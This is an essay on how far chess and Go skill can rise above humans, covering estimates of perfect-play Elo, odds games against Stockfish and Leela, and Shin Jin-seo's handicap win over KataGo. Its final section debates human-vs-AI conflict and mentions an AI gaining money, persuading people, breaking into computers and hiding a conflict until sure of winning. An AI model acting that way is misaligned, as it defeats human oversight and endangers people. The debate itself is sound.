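Regan estimated that perfect play in chess would rate no higher than 3500 or 3600. He compared players' ratings with the size of their errors, found a nearly straight line, and extended it to the point where errors disappear. The line fit so closely that the games of weaker players were enough to determine its endpoint.

He also supposed, on intuitive grounds, that a slightly randomized version of a champion engine could score at least 10–15% against any strategy, because the randomness prevents an opponent from preparing a winning game in advance. A player who scores 10–15% is 300 to 380 Elo points behind. TCEC rated Stockfish at 3226 at the time, which puts the ceiling at roughly 3530 to 3610.

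Ed Felten reached a similar conclusion on the Princeton CITP blog with a simpler calculation. Suppose a player makes an error on 1% of moves and a game lasts 50 moves for each side. The player then averages one error every two games, so at least half the games contain none. Against a perfect opponent, the player breaks even in those games and at worst loses all the others, for a score of at least 25%. The perfect opponent is therefore at most about 200 Elo points ahead.

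Felten's bound holds even if errors cluster, because clustering leaves more games error-free. If errors are independent, about 61% of games (0.99^50) are error-free, and the limit falls to about 145 points. However, the 1% error rate was an assumption. With independent errors on 5% of moves, fewer than 8% of games would be error-free, and the limit would rise to about 560 points.

An engine's error rate also depends on its opponent. In the comments on Regan's post, Peter Gerdes argued that a perfect player could steer an engine into positions where it was likely to go wrong, so the error rate in ordinary games could be far lower than the rate against such a player. Regan replied that his 10–15% figure was meant to hold against any strategy, including one designed to cause errors. He added that an improved AlphaZero could refute him by scoring more than 90% against the randomized Stockfish.

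Engine ratings have since passed 3600, but that doesn't refute Regan's estimate, because the rating scales differ. Even in 2017, another list put the top engines about 200 points higher than TCEC did. Gains since 2017 are a better test, because Regan's estimate left room for only about 270 to 370 points above that year's best engine. On Pohl's list, replacing Stockfish 16's handwritten rules for judging positions with a neural network raised its rating by 295 points, from 3484 to 3779. The developers then reported gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19, which brings the total to as much as 431 points.

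So engines have probably gained more Elo than Regan estimated was left, as measured from unbalanced openings. The gain from ordinary openings must be smaller, so his estimate could still be right. Felten's forecast from January 2018 has the same ambiguity. He expected progress in chess ratings to flatten within a few years. That roughly happened in games between top engines from balanced openings, but not in the tests that Stockfish's developers use.

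Regan's straight line has also become less secure. In *CSE702 Week 2+*, later course notes from the University at Buffalo, he reported that a straight line no longer gave the best fit between ratings and how often players choose an engine's top move, as more games by players rated below 1600 became available. This measure differs from the size of errors, but the change is a reason for caution about extending such lines hundreds of points beyond the data.

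### Estimates from draws and random play

In *God's Chess Rating* (2021), Jeremy Rutman instead plotted the draw rates of humans and engines against their ratings and extrapolated a straight line, which reached 100% at a rating of 5237. He called this "a stab at a lower bound" because the real curve should flatten as it approaches 100% and might reach it only at a much higher rating.

The draw rates of current engines do not fit such a line. Even a line that rose from 75% at Carlsen's peak rating to 100% at 5237 would predict a draw rate of only about 84% at 3700, whereas top engines already draw about 98% of their games from some ordinary openings. The result also depends on whose games one uses. In a comment on Friedel's 2026 article about the ceiling, a reader called jbuczyna recalled that around 2010 he applied the same general method to engine games at increasing time limits and got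 about 3800. He now thinks that 3700 may be closer.

Frederic Friedel, who co-founded the chess software company ChessBase, argued in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) that a sufficiently strong player can always keep the game drawn, so nobody can win against an opponent of similar strength. He estimated that this happens at around 4000 Elo. He gives a reason to expect a ceiling, but not for placing it at 4000 instead of 3800 or 5000. Much of the article consists of ChatGPT's answers to his questions, which don't include a calculation either.

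Random play gives a much looser limit. A player who avoids ridiculous moves and picks at random among three sensible ones has at least a 1 in 3^40 chance of playing a perfect 40-move game, provided at least one of the three is always perfect. If such a game counts as a draw, the player's expected score against a perfect opponent is at least 4 × 10^−20, so the opponent is at most about 7,750 points ahead. Carlsen is surely stronger than the random player, so adding this gap to his peak of 2882 gives an upper limit of about 10,600.

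This limit rises with the length of the game. The games in the Season 27 TCEC final averaged 81.7 moves, which would raise it to about 18,600. The calculation shows that perfect play has a finite rating, but gives little indication of what that rating is.

One can compare the estimates by working out how Stockfish would do against a perfect player if each were correct. Adding the gains reported for the last three versions to Pohl's rating for Stockfish 16 gives the latest version a rating of about 3915. This is rough and probably too high, since the gains are maximums from separate tests.

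| Estimated rating of perfect play | Score it implies for an engine rated 3915 |
|---|---|
| 3500–3600 (Regan) | 86% or more, which is impossible |
| 4000 (Friedel) | 38% |
| 5237 (Rutman) | 0.05%, or about one draw in 1,000 games |
| 10,600 (random sensible moves) | about 2 in 10^17 |

The first row reflects the mismatch between scales as well as any error by Regan. The other rows differ enormously, and choosing between them would require knowing how often Stockfish can draw against a perfect player, which games between imperfect engines do not show.

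### Perfect players with unimpressive ratings

Perfect players could have different ratings, because a drawn position can have many moves that keep the draw. A perfect player that chose among them at random would be as likely to open with an edge pawn as with a strong central move, assuming both keep the draw. It would never lose, but it would keep giving up small advantages, and a strong engine could easily draw with it. Its rating in a pool of engines would be only slightly above their average.

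A perfect player might not do much better against people. If it won 2% of its games against grandmasters rated 2700 and drew the rest, its rating would be 2707. Stockfish, which sometimes errs, would beat the same grandmasters almost every time and earn a far higher rating. But the 2% is a guess, and a perfect player might win considerably more often, because grandmasters make losing errors in drawn positions and it would punish every one.

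A better design would use Stockfish to choose among the moves that keep the draw. This player would also be perfect, but it would win more games by putting its opponents under more pressure. A player that exploited its opponent's weaknesses could do better still by occasionally making a theoretical error that the opponent would fail to punish, much as engines built for odds games set traps for humans. Such a player could have the highest rating in the pool without playing perfectly.

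Perfect play therefore sets a firm ceiling on results only against another perfect player. A player who makes no errors can still gain rating points against imperfect opponents by setting them harder problems, and the size of the gain depends on the opponents.

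## What handicap games show about headroom above humans

Games on equal terms stop measuring a machine's lead once the machine always wins. The best chess engines of 2017 and 2026 are hundreds of Elo points apart, but both would beat nearly any human in nearly every game. Games between top engines mostly end in draws. A handicap makes the contest close again. In chess the stronger side starts without some of its pieces, and in Go the weaker side starts with extra stones. The largest handicap at which the stronger side still scores half the points shows how much disadvantage its skill can overcome against that opponent.

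### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 the blogger titotal ran a small test of this kind, described in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* titotal is rated about 1100 on the International Chess Federation's scale, and Stockfish 14 is rated an estimated 3549. The Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. titotal played the games on the free chess site Lichess, where Stockfish had one second per move.

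| Pieces missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games |
| Rook | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later |
| Knight | Lost every game |

The method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every chance. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, titotal began the queen games with 39 points against 30. After each side lost its bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18. The nine-point lead had grown from 30% to 50% of Stockfish's total, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with. A rook handicap helped much less than a two-bishop handicap because a rook starts in a corner and usually comes into play late.

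Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish, and concluded that some gaps in resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome. The post adds that the equivalent of a queen in a real conflict would have to be much larger than a 30% advantage in numbers, since human generals have often won while heavily outnumbered.

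An extra piece makes up for a larger Elo gap when the player who receives it is stronger. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, the Komodo developer, who estimated that a knight makes up for about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is around international master level, about 600 when the weaker player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds, who lose pieces by accident all the time. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a much stronger player, despite having an extra queen.

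### Gwern's replies

When titotal posted the experiment on the forum LessWrong, Gwern objected mainly that Stockfish's developers had not trained it for games that start with a piece missing. It would never lose its queen so early in a normal game, "even if it was playing God", so its training had included few such positions, while the human could play almost as usual. The result is therefore only a lower bound on what a machine can do at those odds. Gwern pointed out that when DeepMind researchers tested chess variants with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, they retrained AlphaZero from scratch for each one, even for changes as small as a ban on castling in the first ten moves.

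Another commenter thought Gwern had this backwards. Positions without a queen occur in normal chess, and an engine encounters many of them while searching ahead, whereas some of the variants allow moves that are illegal in normal chess. Gwern answered that an otherwise full board with a missing queen is far outside anything Stockfish would reach.

Gwern suggested putting Stockfish on both sides of a handicap game. Such games take few resources, so a tester could play thousands of them to measure how much extra computing power makes up for a missing piece. For example, Stockfish without a queen might get 100 times the computing power of its opponent, in both training and play. He expected the results to resemble the curves Jones found in Hex.

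This experiment would be cleaner, but it would answer a different question. A side missing its queen is almost certainly lost against perfect play. If its opponent plays well enough to convert the advantage every time, it will lose even with 100 or a million times the computing power. How large a handicap a machine can give a human depends on how often humans make mistakes, which can only be measured in games against humans or good imitations of them.

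Gwern also thought Go was a better game for such tests, because a handicap can be adjusted more finely with stones than with chess pieces. He predicted that a material advantage would help the weaker player less in Go than in chess. Go's longer games and larger board give the better player more chances to recover through slightly better moves. He describes the same accumulation of small advantages in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

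A commenter asked whether the handicap needed to equalize two players shrinks at the highest levels. Gwern agreed that it must, writing that "there is only one game tree." Stones and boards stay the same size while the players approach a ceiling, so the equalizing handicap approaches zero.

The concession applies to two players who are both close to perfect. If the machine improves and a particular human does not, the handicap it can give that human grows until the machine plays as well against them as any player could. That final handicap is the human's headroom, measured in stones or pieces.

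### Leela's odds networks

Gwern's claim that titotal's result was only a lower bound soon proved correct. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose neural network learned chess by playing itself, built versions for odds games and let anyone play them on Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) gives their approximate strength:

| Handicap | Net material given up | Strength against humans |
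|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 points | At or above strong grandmaster level |
| Queen for knight (the human starts without a knight) | 6 points | More than 400 Elo above queen odds |
| Queen | 9 points | 2000 to 2700, depending on the time control |

titotal had a Lichess rating of 1600 in games of moderate length. If the queen-odds figures are on the same scale, the Elo formula gives such a player only about 9% against the lowest of them, compared with the 90% that titotal scored against Stockfish. The same handicap thus went from an easy win for an amateur to a likely loss.

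The developers estimate that each additional point of material Leela gives up lowers its performance by about 70 Elo. By that rule, Leela without its queen and both rooks would still perform at roughly 1350 to 2050. The rule is rough, since it predicts a 210 Elo gap between queen odds and queen-for-knight odds, half of what the developers reported.

The 700-point range at queen odds comes from differences in time control. Leela always moves quickly, so a longer time control helps only the human. For *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Gillen (2025) downloaded the games and sorted them by handicap, time control and the human's rating. Gillen compared playing against Leela to playing while tired: "I just keep blundering." One reader with a blitz rating of about 2470 needed around 70 five-minute games at queen odds to score above 50%. Another, who had played perhaps 15 games of chess in their life,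 lost repeatedly at queen odds but beat Leela within about ten games when it started without its bishops and knights.

Gillen suspects that the records overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning often stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast pace. A reader added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. Gillen guessed that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

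The networks have continued to improve, however. Kaufman announced in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the odds versions had played a million games by December 2025, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. The queen-odds version had just received a larger network that gained about 50 Elo against other programs.

LessWrong readers had offered two explanations for Stockfish's weakness at queen odds. Gwern's was that the positions are unfamiliar to Stockfish. The other was that Stockfish picks the best move against a perfect reply and doesn't try to exploit a weaker opponent. This is a serious weakness in a lost position, because every move loses against perfect play, and Stockfish would do better to choose the move a human is most likely to answer badly.

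The Leela project's history supports both explanations. Before building special networks, the developers used ordinary ones with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine expect weaker replies. That was enough for good play at knight odds. Play got worse with more pieces missing, especially a bishop, because the network seemed to "hallucinate" the bishop back onto the board and neglected the resulting weak pawns. Contempt had already dealt with the failure to exploit opponents, so the worse play looks like the result of unfamiliar positions.

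A commenter on Gillen's post who knew the project gave evidence for exploitation. The developers trained the odds networks against Maia, a family of networks that imitate human players. Until recently, Leela played worse when it was allowed to examine more than about 1,000 positions per move, because it found the correct answers to its own traps and stopped setting them. The commenter also believed that the training had covered only knight and queen odds. If so, the networks handled the other handicaps without training on them, which suggests that unfamiliar positions are not a very big obstacle.

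Training against imitation humans from odds positions changes both the starting positions and the opponents, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from each. One could separate the two effects by training another network on odds positions against copies of itself, with no model of human play, and comparing the two networks. Until someone does, Leela's results show at most that chess has more headroom above humans than games against Stockfish suggested. Gillen expects "a moderate but not huge" further improvement from deeper search and from studying each opponent's past games.

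### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Before AI surpassed them, professional Go players wondered what handicap they would need against God. According to Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*, the general view was that two stones would make an even match. Go Seigen, often called the greatest player of the 20th century, and Lee Sedol both gave that answer, while others said three. In the forum thread *Code Name* (2026), a player recalled Go Seigen saying that the result would be uncertain with two stones, but he would be quite sure of winning with three and could bet his life on four.

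In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in Seoul with a two-stone head start. The handicap was worth 17 or 18 points at the start and gave Shin a 99% chance of winning by KataGo's estimate. He lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and the third by 11.5, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out the handicap.

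Shin chose the handicap himself and did not regard the result as a victory over AI. He told Kim Eun-young of the Busan Ilbo that games without a handicap are still too hard, and that a person doing their best can barely hold on (*신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, 2026).

Many players had expected the gap to be wider. Before an earlier handicap event, xela, a member of the *Code Name* thread, had guessed three or four stones, judging by KataGo's games against a professional in 2024. If two stones is close to an even match, the old professionals underestimated machines, but their estimate of the handicap they would need against God may have been about right. KataGo is not perfect, so a perfect player could give Shin at least as many stones as KataGo can. If perfect play were worth one more stone, he would need about three.

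Progress in computer Go has slowed when measured in handicap stones, but this doesn't show that a ceiling is near, because stones are not equal steps in skill. According to Go Magic, strong players in 1998 could still beat programs that had a head start of 25 to 30 stones. By 2008 a program needed nine stones to beat a professional, and by 2016 it needed none. In the ten years since, machines have gained only about two more stones. But a strong player makes better use of an extra stone than a weak one does, so giving two stones to Shin takes far more skill than giving two to a beginner.

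The match is limited evidence because it had only three games. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win such a match more than one time in five. The time limits also favored Shin, who had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

Results were different in fast games. In April 2026 an AI called GreenSpot, which ran on a single graphics chip according to Startup Recipe, played anonymous professionals who had five minutes each and then a few periods of 30 seconds. By xela's count, the AI won its only game at three stones, when the human ran out of time, and lost its only game at four. It won two of three at five stones and lost both at six. Seven games against unknown opponents are weak evidence, but like Leela's results they suggest that there is much more headroom above humans when they have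 to play quickly. xela wondered whether GreenSpot's developers had trained it to complicate positions and provoke mistakes, as Leela's developers had done. A version of KataGo built for that purpose might have done better against Shin.

The match does not clearly support Gwern's prediction that Go would favor the better player more than chess does. Leela can give a knight to grandmasters and KataGo struggled to give two stones to Shin, but nobody has established how many stones a knight is worth, and Leela's opponents had far less time than Shin did. Shin's approach does support Gwern's reasoning. In the second game he played a long, well-known opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and he kept his lead. titotal traded pieces for the same reason and also kept the lead.

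### From games to the world

Everyone in this debate can agree that some disadvantages are hopeless. No player, however clever, can checkmate with a lone king. Leela moved the point at which a handicap becomes hopeless, but some handicaps are still hopeless. People disagree about where that point lies in a conflict between humans and a much more capable AI.

Some people think that resources would decide the outcome because returns to intelligence shrink. One commenter argued to Gwern that the best military ideas come first, such as arranging troops so that they don't shoot one another, and that each later refinement adds less. A perfect general could therefore lose to people with AI tools and perhaps 30% more troops. The commenter thought that people without such tools could also win, but would need a larger advantage.

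This argument holds only if extra intelligence stops being useful not far above the level of people and their tools. It also assumes that resources stay with the side that starts with them. Chess pieces never change sides, but an AI could earn money, persuade people to work for it or break into their computers. A commenter on titotal's post objected that a capable AI would hide the conflict until it was sure to win, in which case people might have lost their initial lead before they tried to use it. Finally, people must be competent enough to use their lead, as titotal was with a rating of 1100 but not as a child.

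The opposing view is that a game's rules set its skill ceiling. Tic-tac-toe has a low ceiling because it has few positions. Chess has many more, and the world has incomparably more than chess. One LessWrong commenter compared people's skill at dealing with the world to a four-year-old's skill in a third game of chess, and cited OpenAI, which had built better language models than the far richer Chinese government. Another replied that China had not put its full budget into the attempt, so the example does not show that skill beats resources.

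Reality almost certainly allows more skill than a board game, but the extra skill only matters if someone with limited information and equipment can use it. In chess, both players see the whole board and every move happens exactly as the player intends. The weather is chaotic, so a better mind with the same instruments gains little when forecasting it a year ahead. Plans carried out in the world need a margin for error, which rules out many clever ones. An AI could gather better information or build better tools, but that takes time and resources.

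A high skill ceiling also doesn't mean that a large handicap can be overcome. Perfect play in chess may be hundreds or thousands of Elo points above the best human, yet a grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time would be very hard to beat. So anyone who expects an AI to win from a weak starting position has to argue that the position is recoverable, as well as that the AI is far more skilled. Anyone who expects humans' resources to protect them has to explain how people would keep the conflict simple, as titotal and Shin did on the board. Traded pieces stay off the board in chess, but either side in a real conflict can build new weapons, find new allies or change what the conflict is about.
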